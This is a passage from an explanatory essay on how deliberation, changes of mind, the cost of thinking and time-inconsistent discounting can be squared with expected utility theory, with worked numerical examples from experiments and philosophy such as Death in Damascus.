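But late evidence can't explain every reversal. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports reversals in a motion task even when no further evidence was available after the first decision. Most of these followed slow first responses, which suggests another mechanism. Repeated reversals seem to be very rare, at least once the hand is moving. In *A threshold-free model of numerosity comparisons*, which models how people judge which of two quantities is larger, participants changed course twice on fewer than 0.3% of trials.

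### From dots to goods

Unlike a choice between Rome and a beach, the dot task has a right answer. Resulaj and colleagues say their model would need to be extended to cover changes of mind that depend on memories or new values. The general idea that applies most easily to such choices is that people can commit before they have taken in all the evidence.

In a few experiments, the choice determined the reward. In *Deliberative Decision-Making in Macaques Removes Reward-Driven Response Vigor*, monkeys chose between cues that stood for different amounts of reward. The path of one monkey's hand bent towards the cue it didn't choose when it had to choose at once, but not when it had time to deliberate first. This agrees with the finding that people who take longer to decide about the dots revise fewer decisions.

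In *Sensorimotor strategy selection under time constraints*, people reaching for two targets of different value changed their minds more often when the time limit was longer. People who use extra time before moving have less to correct, while those who use it during the movement have more chance to correct it, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the dot experiment. Changes of mind were most common when people started moving after a moderate delay.

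The body also affects whether people change course. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) pushed people's arms off course as they reached for a wide target that offered larger rewards in some places than in others. Whether people switched to a different place depended on the state of their motor system at the time. So a person who keeps heading for the first place may have changed their mind about which place is better, but decided that switching isn't worth the effort.

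For choices between ordinary goods, the evidence is less direct. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to three dollars, and then chose between pairs of them. Each snack came up several times, and the value people put on it shifted during the session. A running-total model in which successive pieces of evidence are related, rather than independent, could reproduce these shifts. The proposed explanation is that people work out what a snack is worth while they deliberate, by searching their memories and imagining eating it.

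If so, the ratings people gave at the start were not fixed quantities, and van Gelder's complaint about static utilities is partly justified even for choices between snacks. But the reanalysis compares one choice with later ones, so it doesn't measure how often someone leaned towards the crisps and then took the chocolate.

### Death in Damascus

The other explanation of wavering started with a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because his appointment book listed their meeting in Aleppo.

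Now suppose the man knows that someone filled in the book weeks ago, using very reliable predictions of where he would be, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in. According to causal decision theory, he should judge each city by what going there would cause, treating the book's contents as beyond his control. If he thinks the book probably names Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But as *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) explains, once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book names Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better again.

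Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and suppose the predictions are perfect. Let p be the man's inclination to go to Aleppo, meaning how likely he currently thinks he is to go. Then p is also the probability he gives to the book listing Aleppo. Going there is worth 10(1 − p), and staying in Damascus is worth 10p. At p = 0.9, Aleppo is worth 1 and Damascus 9.

In the 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a way to follow such deliberations step by step. At every step the person works out the expected utilities from their current beliefs, shifts their inclinations towards whatever looks better than their current average, and updates their beliefs to match. One of his rules for the shift, as *dynamic deliberation* notes, is based on a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. In the form given by wo (2008), in *Deliberation Dynamics*, it makes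 the new inclination

p′ = (kp + c) / (k + C)

where c is the amount by which Aleppo exceeds the current average, or zero if it doesn't, and C is the sum of such excesses over all the options. The constant k sets how slowly the person moves.

At p = 0.9 the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Damascus exceeds it by 7.2 and Aleppo falls below it, so c = 0 and C = 7.2. With k = 1, the new inclination is 0.9/8.2, or about 0.11. Aleppo now looks much better, and the next step raises the man's inclination back up to 0.89.

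| Step | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

With k = 1 he swings back and forth forever. With k = 3 the swings shrink and he settles at 0.5, and with k = 100 he moves gradually to 0.5 without crossing it. Near 0.5, each step multiplies his distance from it by about 1 − 5/k. If k is below 2.5, this multiplier is less than −1, so each step takes him past 0.5 and leaves him farther from it than before. If k is between 2.5 and 5, he still overshoots, but by less each time. Above 5, he doesn't overshoot.

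The problem therefore makes the man waver only if he overreacts to what he learns about himself. Armendt notes that if beliefs change continuously instead of in jumps, rules of this kind lead to the balance point without oscillation.

The same rule produces no wavering over the two bets, whatever k is. The odds there don't depend on what the person is inclined to do, so A is always worth 40 and B is always worth −100. If k = 100, an initial inclination of only 0.1 towards A rises to 0.60 in one step and keeps rising. Feedback explains wavering only where leaning towards an option makes that option look worse, as with the two roads.

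The man values survival at 10 and death at 0 throughout his deliberation, but his expected utilities change because his probabilities change. A theory of expected utility can therefore describe a process of deliberation while keeping the static utilities that van Gelder objected to.

### What the balance point recommends

At p = 0.5 each city is worth 5, so the man has no reason to shift either way. Philosophers disagree about what he has achieved by reaching this point.

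Arntzenius (2007) begins *No Regrets* with the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He argues that standard causal decision theory obeys this maxim, while evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence of, breaks it. But he considers the instability in cases like Damascus a real problem for causal decision theory, and developed *deliberational decision theory* to escape it. Under the new theory, deliberation in such cases ends in a balance of inclinations, often called a mixed decision, instead of in one act. In the published version of *No Regrets*, he argues that standard game theory follows from this theory under certain conditions. In the Damascus case, if Death were a player trying to pick the same city as the man, and the man were trying to pick a different one, the equilibrium of their game would also be an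 even chance of each city.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce argues that a person at the balance point has finished taking in the evidence, and that causal decision theory needs no replacement. He was answering a counterexample from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doesn't expect to shoot, but she knows that most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss.

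Suppose Mary thinks a shot would hit with probability 0.9 if she is someone who refrains, and 0.3 if she is someone who shoots. If her inclination to shoot is p, she thinks a shot would hit with probability 0.9 − 0.6p, so shooting is worth 8 − 12p. At p = 0.1 that is 6.8, and causal decision theory seems to tell her to shoot, though Egan thought shooting plainly irrational. Joyce replies that Egan makes her commit too early. As she becomes more inclined to shoot, she learns that she probably has the lesion, and by p = 0.9 shooting is worth −2.8. Armendt similarly replies that the advice to shoot was right only for the beliefs Mary had before she took it seriously.

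Mary's balance point is at p = 2/3, where she is two-thirds confident that she will shoot, and shooting and refraining are both worth 0. Her confidence doesn't mean that she ought to shoot, or even that she should do so two times in three. She still has to do one or the other. Armendt accepts this and describes the last step as breaking a tie.

This tie is unusually hard to break, though. If the man in Damascus breaks it in favour of Aleppo and notices that he has done so, p rises above 0.5 and Damascus looks better. He can act only if he stops deliberating at that point, and his utilities give him no reason to stop. An extra point would settle an ordinary tie, but if staying in Damascus were worth one point more, he would reach a new balance at p = 0.45, with both cities worth 5.5.

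If the book can't predict coin tosses, the man can toss a coin and have an even chance of surviving. But in Paul Weirich's variant of the story, Death finds out about any coin toss and comes for the man wherever he is. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects instead that in many of these cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on miscalculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers Joyce's version. Joyce gives foreseeable regret less weight than Arntzenius does, so his version can allow the man to pick a city he knows he will regret picking.

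### Telling noise from feedback

The two explanations make different predictions about the same payoffs. Suppose one group chooses between the two bets when a random draw decides the state, with a probability of 0.6 for state 1. Another group is told that a good predictor of their choices has tried to set whichever state is worse for the bet they choose, but the setup leads them to start with the same probability of 0.6 for state 1. If attention noise alone makes people waver, both groups should waver equally. If feedback matters, the second group should waver more, and those who adjust their beliefs in the biggest jumps should waver most.

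Noise also explains why choices vary and how long decisions take, which feedback does not. Under the Nash rule, the same starting point always leads to the same path. In Skyrms's dynamics, a step has no fixed length in seconds, and a person who approaches the balance point gradually never quite reaches it.

With feedback, each reversal is a reasonable response to the last. The man turns towards Damascus because he was leaning towards Aleppo. In the diffusion model, leaning towards B doesn't in itself make A more attractive, and the total moves back towards A only because later evidence happens to favour it. Independent noise would not easily explain regular alternation in which each swing sets off the next.

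In the experiments on dots, reaches and snacks, subjects wavered even though nobody was trying to predict their choices and the rewards didn't depend on what anyone expected to do. These experiments show that wavering doesn't require feedback, though they don't test feedback itself. The goal gradient in decision field theory is similar to feedback, in that it pushes people back from whichever of two bad options they are approaching. Someone choosing between two unpleasant operations could therefore swing back and forth without anyone predicting the choice.

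Van Gelder also asked for an account of the distress of deliberating, and neither explanation helps much with that. A running total that hovers around zero makes a choice slow, but people may enjoy taking a long time to choose between two good holidays. Regret seems more promising, but in these theories it is only a comparison of expected utilities. If survival were worth 0.1 instead of 10, and k were a hundredth as large, the man's inclinations would follow the same path. The same table could therefore describe someone who wavers in the same way, but without dread, over which of two cafés is less likely to be full.

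## Can the cost of thinking explain decision times and inconsistent choices?

Decision field theory assumes that people stop deliberating at a threshold, but doesn't explain what determines that threshold. Other theorists start from the fact that thinking uses time and effort that a person could spend on something else. If people think only for as long as it is worth the time and effort, slow choices, mistakes and changing answers may all be compatible with maximising utility.

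### When to stop

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the basic theory of when to stop gathering evidence. In the version that economists apply to choice, a person knows that one of two options is better by a fixed amount but doesn't know which one, and loses the same amount of utility for each further moment spent gathering evidence.

Suppose someone knows that one of the two bets is worth 140 more than the other, but hasn't worked out which. As in the diffusion model, each sample of evidence favours the better bet by 140 on average, with a standard deviation of 280. If the running total is x, the odds that the leading bet is better are e^(x/280) to 1. At a total of 560 that is 7.4 to 1, or 88%. The odds don't depend on how many samples it took to reach that total. If the total is back at zero after twenty samples, the person knows no more than at the start, and the next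 sample costs the same as the first. So if it was worth starting to think, it is worth continuing, and the best threshold stays the same however long the deliberation lasts.

How high the threshold should be depends on the price of a sample, c. The person should choose the threshold that maximises

140 × P − c × E(N)

where P is the chance of picking the better bet and E(N) is the mean number of samples. At a price of 6.2 units of utility per sample, the best threshold is 560. At a price of 1.1, it is 1,120, which makes the person slower but more accurate. A hasty person and a cautious one may therefore have the same utilities but different uses for their time.

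Wald's solution shares a flaw of the simple diffusion model. Because the odds at the threshold never change, slow choices should be as reliable as quick ones, but in many experiments they are more often wrong. (In a choice between snacks, "wrong" means taking the one the person had rated lower.)

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, get a different result by assuming that the person doesn't know how far apart the options are. If the total is still near zero after a long deliberation, someone who knows that the options differ by 140 must attribute this to unlucky evidence and keep deliberating. A person who doesn't know the gap will conclude that the options are probably about equally good, so they have little to lose by taking either. The more evidence they already have, the less another sample can change their estimate. For both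 reasons, their threshold should fall towards zero.

For long deliberations, Fudenberg and colleagues approximate the best threshold at time t by

b(t) = 1 / (2c(1/s² + t/α²))

where c is now the price of a unit of time, s is how widely the person expects utilities to vary, and α is the noise in the evidence. If s and α are both 1 and c is 0.1, this becomes 5/(1 + t), so the threshold is 1 at time 4, 0.5 at time 9 and 0.1 at time 49. When the true utilities differ by 1, a person who stops at a threshold of b has odds of e^b to 1 of being right. That is 73% at time 4, 62% at time 9 and 52% at time 49.

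The formula also implies that people should think longer when choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the houses differ by no more than the lunches do. People expect houses to vary more, so s is larger and the threshold is higher.

### Why quick choices are more often right

People who decide for themselves when to answer can be more accurate when they answer early, even though they have less information. They stop early when the evidence happens to be strong, and strong evidence usually favors the better option. They also tend to stop early when the options are far apart, because such options produce stronger evidence. If somebody else sets the deadline, more time improves accuracy, as in the earlier example.

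Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these two effects together at least cancel the advantage of extra information, provided the person correctly expects how much options tend to differ. The proof covers a mixture of many problems. For a single problem faced repeatedly, the best threshold doesn't have to fall at every moment, so accuracy may not decline steadily.

Comparisons between people can give the opposite pattern. If one person gives up more than another by spending time thinking, that person should answer faster and less accurately. This would fit findings that people who answer trick reasoning questions quickly are less likely to get them right.

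Fudenberg and colleagues also fitted thresholds to data from the eye-tracking experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, in which students chose between snacks. The approximately optimal threshold described more of the students than either a constant threshold or one that fell exponentially. The data were too limited for a formal comparison between the exact optimal threshold and the exponential one, so the results don't show that the students stopped optimally.

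### Ten seconds over ten cents

Suppose someone spends ten seconds choosing between two options that differ in value by at most 10 cents. If each second costs them 2 cents, they have spent 20 cents' worth of time. A coin toss would pick the better option half the time, so even perfect advice would be worth at most 5 cents to them, the cost of two and a half seconds.

Whether they were foolish depends on what they knew. If the options differ by 10 cents in half of such choices and by 2 dollars in the other half, and they can't tell at a glance which kind they are facing, it makes sense to start thinking. But after nine seconds a gap of 2 dollars would probably have become obvious, so it makes less sense to continue.

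Under a cost-benefit theory, closeness can be a reason to think longer or to stop, because a person learns only gradually whether the options really are close in value. If their first estimates are close, further thought has a good chance of changing their choice, so they should think for longer. As they become more confident that the options really are close, they can expect to gain less from changing their choice, so they have less reason to keep thinking.

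Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, tested the prediction that people spend longer on close choices. Across three studies, 712 people each made 27 choices between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. Each person had a one in six chance of receiving their choice on one randomly drawn question.

Chabris and colleagues first used the choices to estimate how steeply people discounted delayed money. In their formula, a dollar delayed by t days is worth 1/(1 + at) dollars now. With a = 0.006, the estimate for one of the studies, $55 in 117 days is worth about $32, so it is easy to choose between that and $54 today. But $75 in 61 days is worth $54.90, almost the same as $55 today. They then used the gap between the two values in each question to measure its difficulty and predict how long people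 took on average. After they allowed for practice, difficulty accounted for 54% of the variance in average decision times across the questions. This rose to 70% when they let the discount rate differ between small, medium and large rewards.

These percentages describe averages over many people. Individual times varied much more. In one study, the mean was 3.4 seconds, but one person took 59 seconds. A diffusion model with a fixed threshold also predicts that close choices take longer, even if the threshold is set badly. So the experiment supports the predicted direction, but doesn't show that people weigh the costs and benefits correctly.

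Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational Time Allocation in Decision-Making*, report that people divide their time poorly between decisions. In their experiments, participants did better by saving time for choices where one option was worth much more than the other, but they spent too much time on choices between options of nearly equal value. They allocated their time better when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long.

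Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) object to calling such behaviour irrational. In their experiment, each second of thought about a choice between lotteries cost money, and they varied the price. People decided faster when time cost more, and made more mistakes when they took less time, as we would expect if they were trading quality against speed. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij argue that this trade-off is compatible with both long deliberation over small stakes and the tendency of slow choices to contain more mistakes. The model with an unknown gap supports them on the second point. But their argument doesn't explain why a cut-off helps. A time limit depends only on the clock, which people could have watched themselves, although they may not have known when to stop.

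In newer experiments, reported in *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs*, Olschewski, Mullett and Stewart had people rate lotteries and choose between them, while varying the cost of time and what people knew beforehand about the difference in utility between the lotteries. People responded to the cost of time, but they deliberated too long when they had no information about the difference, which is the case in which the threshold should fall as time passes. They seem to know that time is valuable, but not to take their own long deliberation as a sign that little is at stake.

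### The value of a computation

Taking another sample is only one kind of thinking. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more general theory for programs that must act before they finish reasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's action, minus the utility lost by delaying. If a computation can't change what the agent does, its value is negative, however much the agent learns from it.

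Their definition helps with the puzzle Schwarz described, in which a maximiser who loses 5 units of utility by calculating always seems to do better by taking A straight away. Someone who doesn't know which bet is better must either guess or calculate. If their guess is right with probability q, guessing yields 40q − 100(1 − q) on average, and calculating yields 35. Guessing is better only if q is above 0.964. Someone who is 90% sure would average 26 by guessing, so they should calculate.

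Estimating the value of every possible computation could take too long, so Russell and Wefald had their programs look only one step ahead. This can make a program stop too soon. Suppose someone is about to buy a flat and could telephone two former tenants. It would take two bad reports to change the buyer's mind. A buyer who looks only one call ahead sees no value in the first call, and so makes neither.

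### A price on information

In 2013, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a model that doesn't describe individual thoughts at all. A person starts with default probabilities of taking each option, perhaps from habit, and pays for moving away from them. The price is proportional to the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the default probability of taking A is q, the person chooses the probability p that maximises

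p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B) − λ[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

where λ is the price of a unit of information. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference, so

u(A) − u(B) = λ[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^((u(A) − u(B))/λ)

With an even default, this is the logistic rule, with the utility difference divided by λ.

For the two bets, let λ be 70. The person then chooses A 88% of the time, which earns 23.3 on average and costs 22.9 in information, for a net gain of 0.4. Choosing A every time would earn 40 but cost 48.5 in information, a net loss of 8.5. Choosing at random would have no information cost but would lose 30 on average. The best policy therefore leaves some choices to chance, so a person who follows it will sometimes answer the same question differently on different days.

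Gumbel noise and a running total with two thresholds also lead to the logistic rule, so a logistic curve in someone's choices doesn't favor any one of these explanations. The information model can handle the two identical brands of tea, which Luce's rule got wrong. If the default probabilities are a half for coffee and a quarter for each tea, and all three are equally good, coffee keeps its half. But the model doesn't explain where those defaults come from or why people group the teas together.

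This model doesn't explain decision times either. A person in the model processes the most information when the utility gap is large, because precision is most valuable then. When the two options are equally good, the person processes none and stays at the default. If each unit of information takes the same time to process, easy choices would take the longest. Chabris and colleagues found the opposite. *Costly decisions and sequential bargaining* (Costain, 2014) makes time part of the theory. Its agent chooses more slowly to be more precise, and the timing of the choice is itself a costly decision.

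### Making do with one sample

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the general idea into a method they call resource-rational analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes it as adding the cost of cognitive resources to the agent's utility function, so that the agent picks the decision rule with the best balance of results and costs. In Lieder and Griffiths's version, the researcher specifies the problem a person is solving, the mental operations available and their costs, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

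Taking just one sample before deciding can be the best strategy when time spent on one decision delays the next. Fudenberg and colleagues cite research by Edward Vul and others that found this to be true under a range of conditions.

Choosing the better of the two bets gains 140 over choosing the worse one, so each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1.4. One sample raises accuracy from 50% to 69%, a gain of about 27. Four samples raise it to 84%, a gain of 48, but four one-sample choices would take the same time and gain 107. This assumes that another choice is always waiting and takes no time to start. If reading each pair of bets takes as long as two samples, taking two samples per choice is better.

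Someone who follows the one-sample policy takes A 69% of the time, just like the person in the random utility model. If asked the same question repeatedly, they would often give different answers, even though the policy makes the best use of their time. The cost of thinking can therefore explain the noise that Thurstone and McFadden assumed.

Researchers have extended the argument to other inconsistencies. Lieder, Griffiths and others argued that people who start from a first guess and adjust it too little may be stopping when a better estimate is no longer worth the extra time. This might account for the high prices that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students put on the riskier bets. Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that decoys can carry useful information. A person may be unsure what two flats are worth but clearly see that the first beats a third, and it makes sense to count that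 in the first flat's favour. This explanation relies more on noisy judgment than on the time that thinking takes, and a careful person could still decide that a decoy designed by a salesman is uninformative.

Thinking too little can also be a mistake. *Pause before action* argues from the same principles that a short pause should help most, because the costs of thinking keep rising with time. It cites an experiment in which people who paused briefly more often chose risky options with a higher expected value.

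### Expected utility with a limited attention span

*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of whether deliberation and expected utility can be combined. Its imaginary decision maker has more than one set of preferences, all of which follow expected utility, and a rule for when to stop thinking.

A person choosing between 30 for sure and an 80% chance of 40 may have no single settled view of how much better 40 is than 30. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues represent this with a collection of utility functions of the form u(x) = x^(1−r), where r measures dislike of risk. At each step the person draws a function at random and uses it to find each option's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that would be just as good. With r = 0, an 80% chance of 40 is as good as 32 for sure, so the safe option is worth 2 less. With r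 = 0.5, the same chance is as good as 25.6 for sure, so the safe option is worth 4.4 more.

The person keeps a running average of these differences and, as if performing a statistical test, works out how confident they can be about which option is ahead. They stop once they are confident enough, but their standard falls with each draw. After k draws they require a confidence of

1 − d(k − 1), or 0.5 if that is higher

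where d measures how quickly they lose patience. If d is 0.1, they require 90% after two draws and 80% after three.

Suppose the first two draws are +4.4 and −2. The average is 1.2, but the draws differ so much that the test gives a confidence of only 61%, so the person keeps thinking. If the third draw is +4.4, the average rises to 2.27 and the confidence to 80%, which is just enough for them to stop and take the safe option.

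Simulations of this process reproduce several patterns from experiments. In one, with d = 0.1 and a mean r of 0.35, the person chooses between the 80% chance of 40 and various sure amounts. When offered 20, they almost never take it, and they decide after about 2.3 draws. When offered 28, they take it half the time, and they decide after about 3.7 draws and with less confidence. More patience makes their choices more consistent. In another simulation, where 64% of the functions rank the safe 30 higher, a person who always stops after two draws takes it 75% of the time, and one who makes about nine draws takes it 96% of the time.

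### How the axioms break

The person now chooses between a 25% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 40. These are the same two options as before, except that each now has a 75% chance of being replaced by nothing. Under independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, anyone who prefers 30 for sure must also prefer the 25% chance of 30. But in experiments since the 1950s, many people have chosen the sure 30 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 40 in the second.

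Every function in the person's collection satisfies independence, but the person can still violate it. Suppose the collection contains only the two functions above, in equal numbers.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for sure, minus the value of an 80% chance of 40 | −2 | +4.4 | +1.2 |
| Value of a 25% chance of 30, minus that of a 20% chance of 40 | −0.5 | +0.275 | −0.11 |

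The signs in each column agree, as independence requires. But cutting the odds shrinks the r = 0 difference to a quarter of its size and the r = 0.5 difference to a sixteenth. The cautious function outweighs the bold one only in the first choice. With enough draws, the person takes the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second.

If the person drew only one function per choice, they would take the safer option equally often in both choices, because each of the two functions favours the safer option in both choices or in neither. In simulations by Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, which use a full range of functions, a difference between the two choices emerges as the person deliberates longer.

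| | Takes 30 for sure over an 80% chance of 40 | Takes a 25% chance of 30 over a 20% chance of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 51% | 51% |
| d = 0.10 | 61% | 41% |
| d = 0.05 | 65% | 37% |
| d = 0.01 | 80% | 23% |

More thought therefore makes the violation worse. This challenges the view that violations of independence are mistakes people would correct on reflection.

But the result depends on what the person averages. If they averaged utilities instead of certainty equivalents, cutting the odds to a quarter would cut every difference to exactly a quarter. The running average and its spread would shrink together, so the statistical test would give the same result at every step and the two columns of the table would be identical. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't break the axiom by itself. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues chose certainty equivalents because utilities from different functions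 have no common scale, whereas sums of money do. That is a reasonable choice, but the explanation works only if people also average certainty equivalents.

The model can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. When the alternative is a sure 27, the simulated person takes an 80% chance of 40 in 97% of choices and a 25% chance of 180 in 66%. When the alternative is a sure 33, they never take the first gamble but still take the second 30% of the time. A model that gives each option a fixed value and adds the same noise to every comparison could not produce this reversal.

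The model accounts poorly for some kinds of inconsistency. Like decision field theory, and for the same reason, it has no systematic tendency towards a majority cycle. Experiments have also found people who like a mixture of two lotteries better than either lottery, or less than both, and the model produces these preferences only under narrow conditions. Navarro-Martinez and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a full description of how people choose.

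The decision maker here stops when they are confident enough for their own taste, without weighing whether more deliberation is worth the time. If we multiply every prize by a hundred, the average difference and its spread both grow a hundredfold, so the statistical test doesn't change. The person would deliberate as long over thirty cents as over thirty dollars, unless d changed. In one simulation, they took the same time to choose between even chances of 60 and 50 as between even chances of 51 and 50.

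### Deciding how to decide

An old objection to any theory in which people think for the best length of time is that finding that length also takes thought. Most people would need several minutes to solve the equation that gave the threshold of 560. At 2 cents a second, five minutes of thinking costs 6 dollars, which is absurd for a choice worth 10 cents. A rational person should therefore first decide whether the equation is worth solving, but that decision takes thought too, and so does deciding how much thought to give it.

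In a 1996 survey of bounded rationality, the economist John Conlisk saw this regress as a serious obstacle to treating deliberation as one more thing to optimise. If we include the cost of solving a problem in the problem itself, we get a new, usually harder problem, which also has a cost to solve. He thought theorists would have to stop at some point and assume that people use a rule they haven't optimised.

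Barton Lipman had given a more hopeful answer in 1991. He modelled an agent who can choose among computations, among ways of choosing computations, and so on. He showed that, under certain conditions, this sequence of ever larger problems converges to one that already includes all the choices about how to choose. It is therefore at least coherent to describe the agent as optimising. But the result doesn't provide a method for finding the solution or reduce the computation needed to find it.

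Another reply is that people don't have to solve the equation each time. Someone who shops every week can learn from experience that it isn't worth standing in front of the yoghurts for long. They can then rely on that habit for years, so the effort of learning it is tiny for each of the thousands of choices it guides. If so, people should stop at sensible times in familiar situations and adjust badly to new ones. The late stopping that Oud and colleagues observed would fit, since few people have had much practice at the experimenters' task. To test the reply properly, an experimenter would need to give people long practice and see whether they learned to stop sooner.

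Navarro-Martinez and colleagues avoid the regress more simply, since their decision maker does not need to know what else the time could be used for. Their rule is unoptimised, of the sort Conlisk thought theorists would need, and it has the insensitivity to stakes already described. The regress therefore counts against the claim that people deliberate optimally, but not against the weaker claim that they stop earlier when thinking is more costly.

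### Costs chosen to fit

The cost of thinking can also explain too much. If someone takes an hour over a small purchase, we can say that they enjoy shopping, and if they buy a house in ten minutes, that they find the subject painful. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost of time can change in any way during deliberation, optimal stopping places essentially no restrictions on the pattern of choices and decision times, so a cost function that is flexible enough is no more informative than a utility function of ones and zeros.

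Restricting the assumptions about the cost of thinking makes the theory testable. Fudenberg and colleagues assume a constant cost of time and normally distributed utilities, and predict that accuracy falls as decisions take longer, which the data could have contradicted. Experimenters can also set a price on time, as Hausfeld and Resnjanskij did, and see whether people decide faster when it rises. But paying people for the seconds they save doesn't reveal the other costs of thinking. *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making* (Schulze, Aka and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on mental costs that arise at different stages of a decision, so elapsed time may be only part of the total cost.

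People also don't always place a constant value on their time. In an experiment on effortful work, Bhui estimated how much people valued their time as they worked. Once they had passed a reference point set by their expectations, they valued it much more and hurried, which reduced the quality of their work and their earnings. A theorist could build such a jump into a model of deliberation, but it would explain hurried decisions only if the expectations were measured separately rather than inferred from the hurry.

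### Was Goetz right about decision time?

In his exchange with Sotala, Goetz claimed that decision time is linked to choice because complicated computations take time. The model by Navarro-Martinez and colleagues includes part of this idea, since it assumes that each draw takes longer when the options have more possible outcomes. In the simulations with d = 0.1, the choice between 30 for sure and an 80% chance of 40 has three outcomes in total and takes 11 units of time. Replacing the sure 30 with a three-outcome lottery increases the time to 18 units. Both choices take about 3.7 draws, so the whole difference comes from the extra outcomes.

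Complexity can't explain the rest. As with the two bets, a close call requires the same arithmetic as an easy one. Yet in the simulations, comparing the 80% chance of 40 with a sure 28 takes over 50% longer than comparing it with a sure 20, because more sampling is needed before one option is clearly ahead. To get that result, the theorist has to assume noisy evidence and a stopping rule, and neither follows from the utility function, however long the function takes to compute.

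A cost of computation makes van Gelder's third complaint less damaging than he thought. The person in Wald's model maximises expected utility, including the cost of time, and so has a predictable distribution of decision times. But predicting that distribution requires the cost of each sample and the person's beliefs about what another sample might show, as well as the utilities of the bets. Two people with the same utilities who differ only in those beliefs should still take different lengths of time to choose.

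## Can a utility function represent preferences that change or reverse as time passes?

The dieter who planned soup on Sunday and ordered a burger on Tuesday may have thought carefully on both days, so the effort of thinking doesn't explain the change. Economists usually explain it by how the dieter discounts the future, meaning how much less they value a benefit because it comes later. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) argued that someone who makes the best possible plan today usually won't want to follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected.

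### Why constant-rate discounting keeps plans stable

Suppose a benefit d years away has a weight of λ(d), and λ(0) = 1. In 1956, the year 1957 is one year away and 1958 is two years away, so a benefit in 1958 counts λ(2)/λ(1) times as much as the same benefit in 1957. Once 1957 arrives, the 1958 benefit counts λ(1)/λ(0) times as much. If these ratios differ, the person will change their mind about some choices between the two years. Preventing this at every distance requires each extra year to multiply the weight by the same number k, so that λ(d) = k^d. This is exponential discounting, and Strotz proved that no other kind keeps plans stable if the weight depends only on the delay.

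Weights attached to calendar dates don't make people's preferences reverse as time passes. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September, his imagined birthday. Someone can give that day extra weight all year without changing their plans, because the weight stays the same as the day approaches.

Many people's choices fit a hyperbolic formula, like the one Chabris and colleagues used, better than an exponential one. Suppose someone values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.05 × days). Today they prefer 50 now to 100 in 30 days, because the later payment is worth only 100/2.5 = 40 to them. If we add 60 days to both delays, 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and 100 is worth 100/5.5 = 18.2, so they prefer to wait for the 100. If they reapply the formula each day, they will stick to this plan for 50 days, until the 50 is ten days away and the two payments are equally attractive. After that, they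 prefer the 50.

An exponential discounter with k = 0.97 per day also values 100 in 30 days at about 40 today. But adding 60 days to both delays multiplies both values by 0.16, making them 8.0 and 6.4, so this person prefers the 50 however long the added delay.

*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that a properly forward-looking person has to be time-inconsistent, because such a person cares about their overall well-being in all future periods, not only their enjoyment in each one. If this is right, departing from exponential discounting is not necessarily irrational.

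A three-day example shows why. On Monday, someone gives a weight of 0.4 to their overall well-being on Tuesday and 0.2 to their well-being on Wednesday, the last day. Their well-being on Tuesday includes 0.4 of Wednesday's enjoyment. On Monday, Wednesday's enjoyment therefore counts for 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 90% as much as Tuesday's. On Tuesday, it counts for only 40% as much as Tuesday's, so the person may well eat a treat they had saved for Wednesday. If they cared directly only about the next day's well-being, the ratio would be 40% on both days.

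### Naive and sophisticated planners

In 1997 the economist David Laibson popularised a simpler formula, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

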